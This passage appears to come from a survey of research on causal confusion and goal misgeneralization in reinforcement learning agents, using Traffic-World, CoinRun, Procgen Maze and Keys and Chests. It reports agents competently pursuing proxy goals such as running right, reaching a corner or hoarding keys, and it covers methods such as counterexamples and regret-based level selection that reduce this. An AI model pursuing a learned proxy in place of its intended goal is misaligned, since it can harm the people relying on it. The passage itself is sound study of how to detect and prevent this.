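| Light | Vehicle ahead | Tile | Only agent that stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Moving | Grey | The one that obeys the light |
| Green | Stopped, with a gap | Grey | The one that copies the vehicle |
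| Green | Moving | Yellow | The one that obeys the tile |

These tests don't require us to guess what a copying agent does on an empty road. They also identify the agent that always drives, because it never stops in any of them.

### Four times as many updates

Gupta and colleagues used conservative Q-learning to train agents on two versions of the data, one with the tile in the images and one without. They sampled both versions uniformly, so every data point was equally likely to be picked for an update. After each epoch (a fixed block of training), they measured the average reward over the four scenarios. They ran the training seven times and plotted the average of the middle half of the runs.

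With the tile present, the agent needed four times as many gradient steps (small adjustments to the network) to converge to the solution that the agent without the tile had found. The tile delayed learning, but the agent eventually recovered, so the experiment is not evidence that a planted cue permanently confuses an agent when the data contain some counterexamples.

Gupta and colleagues suggest why an agent trained with uniform sampling might eventually learn to handle the cases where the tile misleads. Each update in Traffic-World used 512 data points, and on average the tile misleads on only about ten of them. Early in training, the agent can remove most of its error by learning to follow the tile. Once its error on the common cases is close to zero, the ten exceptions account for most of the remaining error and begin to shape the updates. When such exceptions were sampled more often,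 the agent learned at close to the speed of the agent without the tile.

A delay can still matter a great deal, because a researcher may stop training before the agent recovers. In offline reinforcement learning, more training can also make an agent worse, so Gupta and colleagues looked for the point where the agent solved the most scenarios. They counted one method as better than another only if its lead lasted for at least two further evaluations.

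### One average for four different tests

Averaging the reward over the four scenarios hides which ones an agent fails. Suppose agent A waits for the yellow tile on a clear road but stops at every red light, while agent B ignores the tile but drives through the light that turns red as it arrives. Both pass three of the four scenarios, even though agent A's mistake holds up traffic and agent B's is dangerous.

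Comparing rewards instead of pass rates can be even more misleading. Under Gajcin and Dusparic's rewards, an agent that waits at a green light for a full 200-step episode gets −200, while an agent that runs a red light on its fifth step gets about −15. An average over scenarios would rank the dangerous agent well above the one that waits. Traffic-World's penalties may be different, but the same problem arises wherever different mistakes have different penalties.

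The plotted curve also averages over training runs, so a value halfway up could mean that every run passes half of the scenarios or that half of the runs pass all of them. The scenarios are deterministic, so each needs to be played only once per trained network. Seven runs on four scenarios would give 28 results, which would fit in a small table. Unlike the reward curve, that table would show whether the agents learned to ignore yellow tiles before they learned to stop at red lights.

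### The control data still contain the vehicle

Both versions of the dataset come from the same traffic, so removing the tile leaves the leading vehicle in place. Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent could learn to follow this vehicle instead of the rules of the traffic light. They added the tile as a related cue that they could test explicitly.

So the fourfold delay comes from adding the tile and excludes any delay the vehicle already causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent needs 1,000 updates when no cue is misleading, 3,000 when it can copy the vehicle, and 12,000 when the tile is there too. Comparing the last two gives a factor of four, although the two cues together have slowed learning by a factor of twelve. The vehicle may instead have slowed learning very little, but the experiment did not measure its effect.

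A third dataset could settle this by making it unreliable to copy the vehicle ahead. The light would often turn red with the agent at the front of the queue, or the vehicle ahead would sometimes run the light. Adding a tile that flashes at random would also show how much of the delay comes from clutter alone.

### Confusion in agents that learn by live play

Lyle and colleagues argue that agents can suffer from causal confusion even when they learn by live play. Many researchers had regarded it as a problem for imitation or for tasks with hidden information, because agents that play live can experiment. In Lyle and colleagues' account, live play helps only if the agent visits situations where the cue and the cause do not occur together, which depends on the policy that collects the data.

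Their traffic grid illustrates how this could happen. An agent might discover early on that it can reach the goal by staying close behind the vehicle ahead. Because this earns good rewards, the agent would explore less and stay close in nearly every episode. It would then seldom reach the light alone, so even another million episodes of the same driving would give it little chance to learn that a red light matters when no vehicle is in front.

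Lyle and colleagues formalize the problem for a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such tasks, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. They find that many algorithms become causally confused when they explore too little, including some with PAC-MDP guarantees. Under such a guarantee, an algorithm will, with high probability, act nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps in the environment where it learns. An agent can meet that standard and still be wrong about situations it rarely encounters there. In Lyle and colleagues' demonstrations, even mild changes to the environment could cause causally confused agents to fail catastrophically.

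Lyle and colleagues propose an exploration strategy that treats possible causes as hypotheses and tests them by acting. Gajcin and Dusparic describe it as forcing the agent into states that challenge the correlations it may have learned. In the traffic example, the agent might wait until the other vehicle has gone, then see what happens at a red light. Lyle and colleagues report that their strategy avoided causal confusion better than existing methods on a range of tasks.

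*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) appears to contradict them. It argues that an agent learning from its own experience has no unobserved confounder that influences both its exploratory actions and its rewards. The probabilities it estimates are therefore causal:

P(r | s, a) = P(r | s, do(a))

The left side is how often reward r follows when the agent happens to take action a in state s. The right side is how often it would follow if someone made the agent take that action. The two can differ in recordings of another player, as they did in masked Pong.

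Both positions can be true. The equation covers the effect of an action in a state that the agent has visited, but it does not determine which part of the state produced that effect. If the tile is yellow in every visited state where the light is red, and grey in all the others, then "stop on red" and "stop on yellow" earn exactly the same return. The agent observes the whole state, but its training did not cover a red light with a grey tile. It therefore has no estimate on either side of the equation for that combination, and its network has to extrapolate from states that look similar.

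*Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020) had already constructed a small example of this kind for a program that learns a causal model of its environment. An agent acting at random very rarely reaches one state, so the model predicts the training data better if it relies on a feature that does not cause the reward. The paper defines the correct causal graph as the one with the smallest prediction error under the worst possible policy, which is the way of acting that most exposes the model's mistakes. A spurious link that fits data from random behavior would then also have to fit data from behavior chosen to expose it.

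Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, later showed the effect with ordinary PPO agents in another small grid, the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, then has to travel to the right and choose the goal of the same color. The matching goal is worth +1 and the other −1, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. The agent can remember the signal, but it is easier to always take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple. It can then choose the goal based on its position and forget the signal. The agent's own habit, not the experimenters, created this correlation between position and goal, which Suau and colleagues call policy confounding.

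In one test, the trained agents ran through a maze with a patch of ice in the middle that slides the agent from the upper path to the lower one or back. Over ten trials, average return dropped because agents that had slipped could no longer choose the correct goal. The ice did not change which goal gave the reward, and an agent could have moved between the paths in the original maze too. An agent that still remembered the signal would have had all the information it needed to choose correctly.

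## What do Procgen agents pursue when the goal is always in the same place?

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built misleading correlations into the levels of Procgen games, whereas the one in the Frozen T-Maze came from the agents' own habits. In most of the games, the correlation had no exceptions during training, so the reward never favored the true goal over the proxy.

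The agents trained online with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. They saw one frame at a time, had no memory, and encountered the altered levels only after training.

### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. In every training level, the coin is at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

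For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agents usually ran past it to the end of the level, although they sometimes hit the coin by accident. They still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies on the way. The result was consistent across training runs with different random seeds.

Getting the coin and moving right earn the same 10 points on every training level, but moving right is probably easier to learn because a network can do it without recognizing a coin. Training on 100,000 varied levels didn't prevent agents from learning to move right instead of getting the coin, because the coin was in the same place in all of them. When the researchers put the coin in random places in even a small share of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often.

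### Lost skills and wrong goals

Researchers had mostly studied agents that stop behaving sensibly in unfamiliar levels, which Langosco and colleagues call a failure of capability generalization. The CoinRun agents kept their skills but used them to get to the wrong place, an example of goal misgeneralization.

As in the blue-door example, these failures can't be told apart by score alone, so Langosco and colleagues recorded what happened in each episode. They counted an episode as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if the agent reached the end of the level without getting the coin.

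They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than incompetence. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach outcomes that an incompetent one never would. CoinRun doesn't test this claim, because the worst outcome in the game is a missed coin.

Their formal definition requires that the agent's reward in the new levels be low and that its behavior look more like the pursuit of some goal than like a fixed set of reactions. It doesn't require the network to represent a goal explicitly. "Move right" describes what the CoinRun agent does, but other descriptions might fit equally well.

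### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues made a similar change to Procgen's Maze, in which a mouse looks for cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

The maze result shows more than the CoinRun result, because a CoinRun agent can make a lot of progress by running right and jumping. In a maze, the walls often force the mouse to move left or down before it can get closer to the corner. The agent had learned to find its way to the corner through mazes it had never seen, so poor navigation doesn't explain why it failed to reach the cheese.

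Abdel Sadek and colleagues reproduced the result in 2025 with new code and the cheese in the top left corner. Their agents observe a 15-by-15 grid of true-or-false values marking the positions of walls, cheese and so on, rather than a picture. The cheese can't be too small or blurred to see in such a grid, so that can't be why an agent passes it by.

They also scored the same test episodes with two reward functions. The true reward gave 1 point for reaching the cheese, and the proxy, which was not used in training, gave 1 point for reaching the corner for the first time. When the cheese was away from the corner, the agents trained without counterexamples scored low on the true reward and high on the proxy. They did well on new levels with the cheese in the corner, so they could still solve mazes.

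In another of their games, the mouse trains in mazes where the cheese lies on a dish, then is tested in mazes where the two are apart. As before, mice that had rarely or never seen them apart in training scored low on the true reward and high on a proxy reward for reaching the dish. The cheese and dish appear in random places, so the misleading cue is an object rather than a location.

### Does the mouse see the cheese?

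An agent might ignore the cheese because its network never learned to detect it, or it might detect the cheese and go elsewhere anyway. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) investigated these possibilities in maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The 15 networks were numbered by the size of the region that contained the cheese in training. The cheese was always in the top right square for network 1 and could be anywhere in the top right 5-by-5 block for network 5.

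Networks 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside that 5-by-5 block. Mini and colleagues tested Network 5 on 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside the block and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. Network 5 still reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

Its choices were fairly predictable. A statistical model using three distances predicted 82.4% of them correctly, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The three distances were:

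- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner;
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, because an efficient mouse's route would depend on how many steps away the cheese is, not on how close it is through a wall. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues more than one goal and that cheese nearby on the screen draws the mouse toward it.

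They then looked inside network 5. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers computed from the picture. In 11 of these channels, the high values marked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the numbers in those channels with numbers from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with only 11% when the replacement numbers came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. They could often send the mouse to a different part of the maze by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers.

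So network 5 can go to the corner even though it has located the cheese. Network 1 may not have located it, since it had no need to detect cheese in training. Both agents can show the same mistaken behavior, but correcting network 1 might require teaching it to recognize cheese, which network 5 can already do.

### A yellow gem or a red line?

Location was the misleading cue in the CoinRun and corner experiments. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, so no part of the maze was more rewarding than any other. They then gave it mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, both placed at random. The agent had to choose by appearance between the gem, which matched the training goal in color, and the red line, which matched it in shape.

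The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach it. The paper mentions no matching exclusion for mazes where the gem blocked the way to the line. In those mazes, even an agent heading for the line would have touched the gem first, so the percentage may slightly overstate the preference for yellow.

It's also debatable whether the agent made a mistake. In CoinRun, the reward function still applies after the coin moves, and the agent plainly misses the reward. Here, the training reward was for reaching a yellow line, and the test mazes don't contain one. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the agent's behavior goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines rather than gems.

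However, Procgen shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, ran the original code and found that this made the line disappear about 50% of the time, but the gem only about 20%.

To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose the two objects disappear independently, the agent goes to the visible object when it can see only one, and it finds either one equally often when it can see neither. An agent with no preference would then reach the gem first in about 65% of mazes, and one that always preferred the gem would do so in 85%. The observed 89% is much closer to the figure for a real preference, but comparing it with an even split overstates that preference because the objects aren't equally visible.

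Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends, pure colors and objects that stayed visible. Training took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. They started with 100 that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial network and the training levels. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

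The proposed explanation depends on how a computer stores color. The network receives separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green, so the agent can find a yellow line using either grid. Against a black background, an agent that relies on green can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and appears to prefer color. If the line is green, the same agent can see both objects and may choose the line, which would look like a preference for shape.

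To check this, they trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly. Those that preferred green also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line, and the red-green preference accounted for 56% of the variation in that choice. This supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape may also have mattered to it.

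A newer experiment found the opposite overall preference, for shape over color. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents on their own 8-by-8 mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. In a model fitted to a larger set of agents, the cross, plus and ring each had more influence than any color, although red and blue had more influence than the diamond.

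Brown and Young attribute this to a known tendency of convolutional networks to rely on shape. Image size may also have contributed. Each square of their maze is 16 pixels wide, while a 25-by-25 Procgen maze shrunk to 64 pixels has about two and a half pixels per square, so little shape is visible. But squares in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small mazes were about 13 pixels wide, and color channels still mattered there. The studies also used different networks and rewards, and Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so it isn't safe to conclude that agents generally follow either color or shape.

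### Collecting keys that open nothing

A proxy goal can also be a useful step toward the true goal. In Keys and Chests, which Langosco and colleagues adapted from the Procgen game Heist, the agent explores a maze that contains both objects. It picks up a key by touching it, but this earns no reward. Touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest, uses up the key, and earns a reward.

The training levels have twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels have twice as many keys as chests. The number of chests an agent can open is at most

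min(number of keys, number of chests)

With 3 keys and 6 chests, the agent can open at most 3 chests, and each key it picks up lets it open one more. Chests are easy to find, so an agent that concentrates on keys does well. With 6 keys and 3 chests, the agent can still open at most 3 chests, but three of the keys are useless. The rules are the same in both cases, and the change in ratio only makes chests scarce instead of keys.

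On the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. The agent already had those keys, so this behavior suggests that the image of a key attracted it whether or not picking one up would be useful.

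Collecting keys is imperfectly correlated with reward in this game. An agent that collected keys but never touched a chest would earn nothing in training, so the trained agent could not have learned to pursue only keys. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this goal was easier to learn because the agent reaches keys more often than it opens chests.

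The habit's effect on reward depends on the time available. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, opening a chest 40 steps late reduces its value by only about 4%. But if the episode ends during the detour, the agent gets no reward for that chest. The score could therefore change little even when the behavior clearly changes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version with 3 keys and 10 chests in the usual training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test levels. They found it hard to write down a proxy reward for this game, so they tracked the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. Carrying more than three is a sign of collecting too many keys, because no test level has more than three chests. Agents trained on few or no levels of the test kind carried too many keys and opened fewer chests.

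### The actor runs right, and the critic expects a wall

PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, which estimates value, the return the agent can still expect from its current situation. During training, PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic's estimate. After training, the actor chooses actions without using the critic.

In CoinRun, the two parts of Langosco and colleagues' agents learned different proxies, even though they shared most of one network and split only near the end.

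The researchers tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In saliency maps of the critic's output, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The researchers acknowledge that these maps are weaker evidence, because they don't rule out that the coin also has some effect.

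The training rewards help explain why the critic would rely on the wall. If the agent is k steps from the coin and certain to survive, the correct value is 10 × 0.999ᵏ. This value is about 8.2 at 200 steps and 10 at the coin, and the risk of dying on the way makes the earlier values even lower. An accurate critic must therefore detect when the end is near, and the wall is as reliable a sign of that as the coin and much bigger.

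To test the actor, Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so the agent could run through it. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin usually is in training, and the actor continued into situations with lower estimates.

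They conclude that the actor had learned "move right" while the critic had learned "move to the wall". The behavior is very clear from the 114 cases, but the conclusion about the actor's goal is less certain. In training, the episode ends when the agent touches the coin beside the wall, so the agent never practices stopping. Even an actor that used the wall to find its way might keep running after reaching it. Adding a tall wall to the left of the starting point would test whether walls attract the actor at all.

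Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a reason why the actor and critic might pick up different cues. They trained PPO agents on Procgen with a separate network for each and measured what information each network extracted from the picture. Compared with a shared network, the actor's network contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the critic's contained 35% more. It was also easier to tell which action the agent had just taken from the actor's network than from a shared one, and harder from the critic's.

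This makes sense because an actor can treat two situations as the same if they call for the same action, while a critic has to distinguish them if one is closer to a reward. Garcin and colleagues argue that a shared network generally can't be ideal for both. They studied separate networks and didn't test for goal misgeneralization, so their results don't show that this happened in the shared network Langosco and colleagues used.

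Because of this mismatch, a researcher who inspects only the critic might conclude that the agent's goal is to reach the wall, and so predict its behavior wrongly. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could learn a proxy even if the critic estimated the true value correctly.

### When can an agent learn the wrong goal?

Langosco and colleagues propose two conditions for goal misgeneralization:

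1. The training levels are varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in new situations.
2. Some proxy goal correlates with the true goal in training and comes apart from it, at least partly, in the test.

If the training levels are too alike, an agent tends to memorize a sequence of moves and loses its competence as soon as the walls or starting point change. The variety that Procgen's designers introduced to improve generalization therefore also makes it possible for an agent to navigate new levels competently while pursuing the wrong goal.

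The argument for the other condition starts from the agent's high reward in training, which means that whatever goal it seems to pursue must correlate with the true goal there. If that correlation also held in the test, the agent would earn a high reward again by competently pursuing the learned goal, so there would be no failure.

Langosco and colleagues stress that both conditions are easy to meet but not sufficient together, since an agent can train on varied levels with a perfect proxy available and still learn the true goal. Which goal it learns depends on the inductive biases (built-in tendencies) of the network and training method. An agent is more likely to learn a proxy that uses simpler features, such as "move right", or one it gets feedback on more often, such as collecting keys. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but left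 them caring more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

The two conditions don't determine which object an agent pursues. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's first experiment, all 100 agents trained on mazes from the same generator with the same reward, so both conditions applied to them equally. The agents differed only in their random seeds, yet some chose the green line over the yellow gem and others chose the gem.

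An agent's earlier training can also affect its preferences. Brown and Young trained 96 of their agents on one goal object and then on another. The agents kept some preference for features of the first object, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents developed a stronger preference for it and learned less about the second object's new features. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red plus would have a stronger preference for red, and a weaker one for the plus shape, than if the first object had shared nothing with the second. Reversing the order could change the final preferences considerably in such cases, but a model that ignored the order predicted the agents' choices almost as well as one that included it.

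## How many counterexamples does an agent need before it drops the shortcut?

In most of the Procgen experiments, the shortcut worked in every training level. Some researchers have since varied the counterexample rate α, the share of training levels that distinguish the shortcut from the true goal. They train otherwise identical agents at different values of α, then test every agent on distinguishing levels alone. Even across three similar grid games, the value of α at which ordinary training began to produce agents that pursue the true goal ranged from about 1% to about 10%.

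### Random coins in 2% of levels

In an early test of this kind, Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that differed in how often the coin appeared at a random place instead of at the right-hand end. Random coins in just 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, greatly reduced how often the agents ran past the coin in the test, and larger shares reduced it further. Since 2% was the smallest share above zero that they tried, a lower one might have worked too.

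The true counterexample rate was a little below 2%, because a randomly placed coin sometimes lies where an agent that only runs right will hit it. To account for these accidental hits in the test, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. Agents trained without any random coins missed somewhat less often than this, so they may not have ignored the coin completely.

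When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that these agents ignored it. The disagreement isn't surprising, because the two groups used different training algorithms and the network used by Shah's group had a memory.

### Moving the goal a little, many times

A researcher can also keep every goal near its usual place and vary how far it can be from that place. Langosco and colleagues did this in Maze by putting the cheese at random within a square region in the top right corner, whose side length ranged from 1 to 16. Agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

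This result is odd if one considers only α. Suppose the region is 5 squares wide and the cheese is equally likely to be on any of its 25 squares. The rule "go to the exact corner" then fails in 24 of 25 levels, a counterexample rate of 96%. The agent can fall back on a vaguer rule, "go to the top right area and look for cheese there", which works in every level and so has a counterexample rate of 0%. A researcher who reports α therefore has to say which proxy the counterexamples are meant to break.

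Shah and colleagues had more success with a similar experiment in CoinRun. They trained agents with the coin spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, and these agents went on to collect coins placed anywhere. The results are averaged over ten training runs, with the best network from each run tested on 1,000 episodes. In most training levels the coin was short of the end, so the agents saw many mild counterexamples rather than the few drastic ones that Langosco and colleagues' agents saw.

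A narrow spread worked in CoinRun but not in Maze, possibly because CoinRun's picture scrolls with the agent, which makes "the last fifth of the level" hard to recognize. Maze shows the whole maze at once, so the top right is always the same part of the picture. Neither group tested this explanation.

### From one level in 100,000 to one in ten

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied α most systematically, using their three grid games. They wrote one generator for ordinary levels and another for distinguishing levels, and drew from the second with probability α. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and also trained agents at α = 0 and α = 1 for comparison.

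Their ordinary training method, domain randomization, draws fresh levels from this fixed mix for every round of play and then updates the agent with PPO. It produced these approximate thresholds:

| Game | Proxy goal | Counterexample rate at which agents pursued the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the corner | about 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | about 1% |

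A run of 200 million steps covered about 1.6 million levels, if each of the 256 copies of the game got one new level per 128-step round of training. At α = 0.00001, the agent would meet about 16 counterexamples in the whole run. At α = 0.01, it would meet about 16,000, which still wasn't enough to make it drop the shortcut in Cheese in the Corner.

The rates slightly overstate how many useful counterexamples the agent sees. In about 7% of the mazes from the distinguishing generator for Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so the agent can't learn from those mazes to tell the cheese from the corner. The test includes such mazes too, so no agent can get a perfect score. The scores of the agents trained at α = 1 are a realistic maximum.

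Agents shift from the proxy to the true goal gradually. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained agent from each setting on 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point but different cheese positions. Agents trained with more counterexamples generally found the cheese in more positions. Some agents missed it only on certain squares, so a single threshold for a game doesn't capture these partial successes.

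### How little a rare counterexample costs

An agent can follow a shortcut that rarely fails and lose very little reward. If the paint is swapped in 2% of the blue-door rooms, the shortcut still earns an average return of 0.98, which is 0.02 below the best possible. If training stops within 0.02 of the best return, the agent may still fail in every swapped room.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalizes this example. It allows a trained policy's return to fall up to ε below the best training return. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy within that margin is optimal for the proxy goal in the new levels but falls short on the true goal by more than βC. Here β is the share of distinguishing levels after training, and C is the minimum loss that makes a level count as distinguishing. With β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the policy falls short by more than 0.45.

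The proof follows the same steps as the example. By definition, the shortcut policy matches the best policy on non-distinguishing levels. It loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, because returns range from 0 to 1. Its average loss is therefore at most α, which is within the margin ε.

If distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of training, a policy that loses more than C in each of them loses more than αC on average. If training guaranteed an average return within ε of the best, it couldn't end at that policy when α is at least ε/C. But nobody knows ε for a real network. An agent that scores 0.98 may be following a shortcut, or it may occasionally take a wrong turn.

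Theorem 1 also shows only that a bad policy can pass, not that training will find it, and it leaves out the network's built-in tendencies by design. In CoinRun, when 2% of the coins were placed at random, following the shortcut reduced the reward by less than 2%, yet most of the benefit of random placement had already appeared.

### Picking levels by regret

One way to make rare counterexamples count is to train on them more often. But a researcher may not know which levels they are, or even what the proxy goal is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore studied methods that pick levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent's policy earns there:

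regret(π, level) = max over all policies π′ of return(π′, level) − return(π, level)

A mouse that always goes to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there, but nearly 1 when the cheese is somewhere else and the mouse never gets it. A program that searches for high-regret levels will therefore find distinguishing levels without anyone labeling them. Once the mouse has learned to go to the cheese, regret on those levels falls and the program can select others.

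The ideal version of this training minimizes the regret on the worst possible mix of levels, an objective called minimax expected regret. By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best return in the new levels, whatever share of them is distinguishing. The argument takes three steps:

1. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level. Its regret is 0 everywhere, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0.
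2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels.
3. The levels the agent meets after training are one such mix, so its return there is at most ε below the best.

This argument doesn't depend on the counterexample rate. A corner-seeking mouse has a worst-case regret close to 1 whether distinguishing levels make up 10% or 0.001% of the original mix.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions, though. The program has to find the worst levels, the agent has to be able to train in them, and the reward has to be correct there. The guarantee is also weaker if the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose two mazes look identical at the start but have their cheese behind different doors. No policy is perfect in both, so some regret is unavoidable, and training gives the agent no incentive to lower its regret in other levels below that amount.

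When Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose levels by how badly the agent scored, instead of by regret, the program mostly collected mazes with unreachable cheese. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of its stored levels were unsolvable for most values of α, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents learned almost nothing, even about levels with the cheese in the corner. An unsolvable maze has no regret, because no policy could do better, so a program that measures regret correctly leaves it out.

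### What the regret methods achieved

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical approximations to this ideal. Prioritized level replay (PLR) draws levels from the training mix, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps a store of 4,096 high-regret levels for the agent to train on. ACCEL does the same but also edits stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point.

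They paired each method with two ways of estimating regret. The first used the highest return any version of the agent had earned so far in that level as a stand-in for the best possible return. The second, which they call an oracle, calculated the best possible return with a shortest-path algorithm. The oracle only works in games simple enough to solve exactly, so it mainly shows what better estimates could achieve.

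In Cheese in the Corner, all of these combinations led the mouse to the cheese at α = 1%, where ordinary training failed. ACCEL with the oracle stayed robust in all three games at every rate above zero, down to one level in 100,000. PLR with estimated returns was the least robust overall.

ACCEL has an advantage because when it finds a rare maze with the cheese away from the corner, it can fill its store with versions that have different walls and starting points. In the main experiments the edits never moved the cheese, so they couldn't turn an ordinary maze into a counterexample. At α = 0, ACCEL therefore had no counterexamples to edit, and the agents pursued the proxy.

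When the researchers allowed an edit that moved the cheese to a random square, ACCEL prevented the problem even at α = 0, because the edits produced counterexamples. Researchers can therefore supply counterexamples by changing existing levels, even if the original mix has none.

These methods also take longer to run. In the two cheese games, a run took about 80 minutes instead of 40 because they play extra levels to measure regret. All the methods in the comparison updated the agent on the same amount of play, but these ones played more in total. Some of their advantage could therefore come from searching through more levels, although a test with much longer ordinary training suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

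### A bad estimate in Keys and Chests

Keys and Chests was the exception to the good results. There, ACCEL with estimated returns did worse than ordinary training.

The trouble comes from using the highest return so far as a substitute for the best possible one. Suppose the agent is in a distinguishing level, with 10 keys and 3 chests, and spends most of its time on keys. It has never opened more than one chest there, and it still opens one. Ignoring discounting, the estimates look like this:

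| Level | Best possible | Highest so far | Current average | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

These invented numbers show how the ranking can reverse. The distinguishing level has more true regret, but the program ranks the ordinary one higher. The estimate can reflect a better strategy only after the agent has found one by chance, which seldom happens when chests are scarce.

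Cheese in the Corner is easier, because the mouse only has to reach the cheese once by accident for the program to record that the level is solvable. If the mouse then goes back to missing the cheese, the estimated regret is high.

Editing levels seems to have made matters worse in Keys and Chests. ACCEL filled its store with copies of levels that the faulty estimates favored, and it did worse than PLR. ACCEL worked well with exact regret, so the failure came from the estimates and not from editing alone.

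### Two hundred mazes in a fixed dataset

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset is limited to the counterexamples already in it, although it can study them more than once.

Gupta and colleagues built their skewed Maze dataset from 6,000 episodes with the goal at the top right and 200 with the goal placed at random. Counterexamples therefore make up about 3% of the episodes (200 of 6,200), or slightly less if some of the random goals landed at the top right.

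The paper reports these numbers inconsistently. A figure caption lists 6,000 fixed goals and 200 random ones, while the appendix lists 6,000 random goals and 200 fixed ones. The appendix has probably swapped the two, because the main text describes "mostly" top-right goals and the agents mastered the fixed-goal mazes first. With the appendix's numbers, about 97% of the episodes could have been counterexamples, and the agents would have had little reason to favor the corner. The 3% figure is based on this inference and has not been checked against the released code.

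Agents that sampled uniformly from this dataset learned the route to the corner well. Even those that scored poorly when the goal was placed randomly could reach the top right of hard mazes, so they had learned to navigate but were heading for the wrong place.

### Sampling where the networks disagree

Gupta and colleagues address this with active sampling, which keeps the same dataset but changes how often the agent trains on each part. They train several value networks together, each of which estimates the return from every possible action. The networks' estimates tend to be similar in common situations, where all of them have trained on many examples. The estimates are more likely to differ in rare situations, so these differences can help identify counterexamples.

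The procedure works on transitions, the single steps that make up recorded episodes:

1. Train all the networks with uniform sampling for one epoch, because the disagreement between untrained networks is mostly noise.
2. For every transition in the dataset, measure how much the networks disagree about the action.
3. Sample transitions with probability proportional to that disagreement, and train on them.
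4. Recalculate the scores every few updates, since the networks change as they learn.

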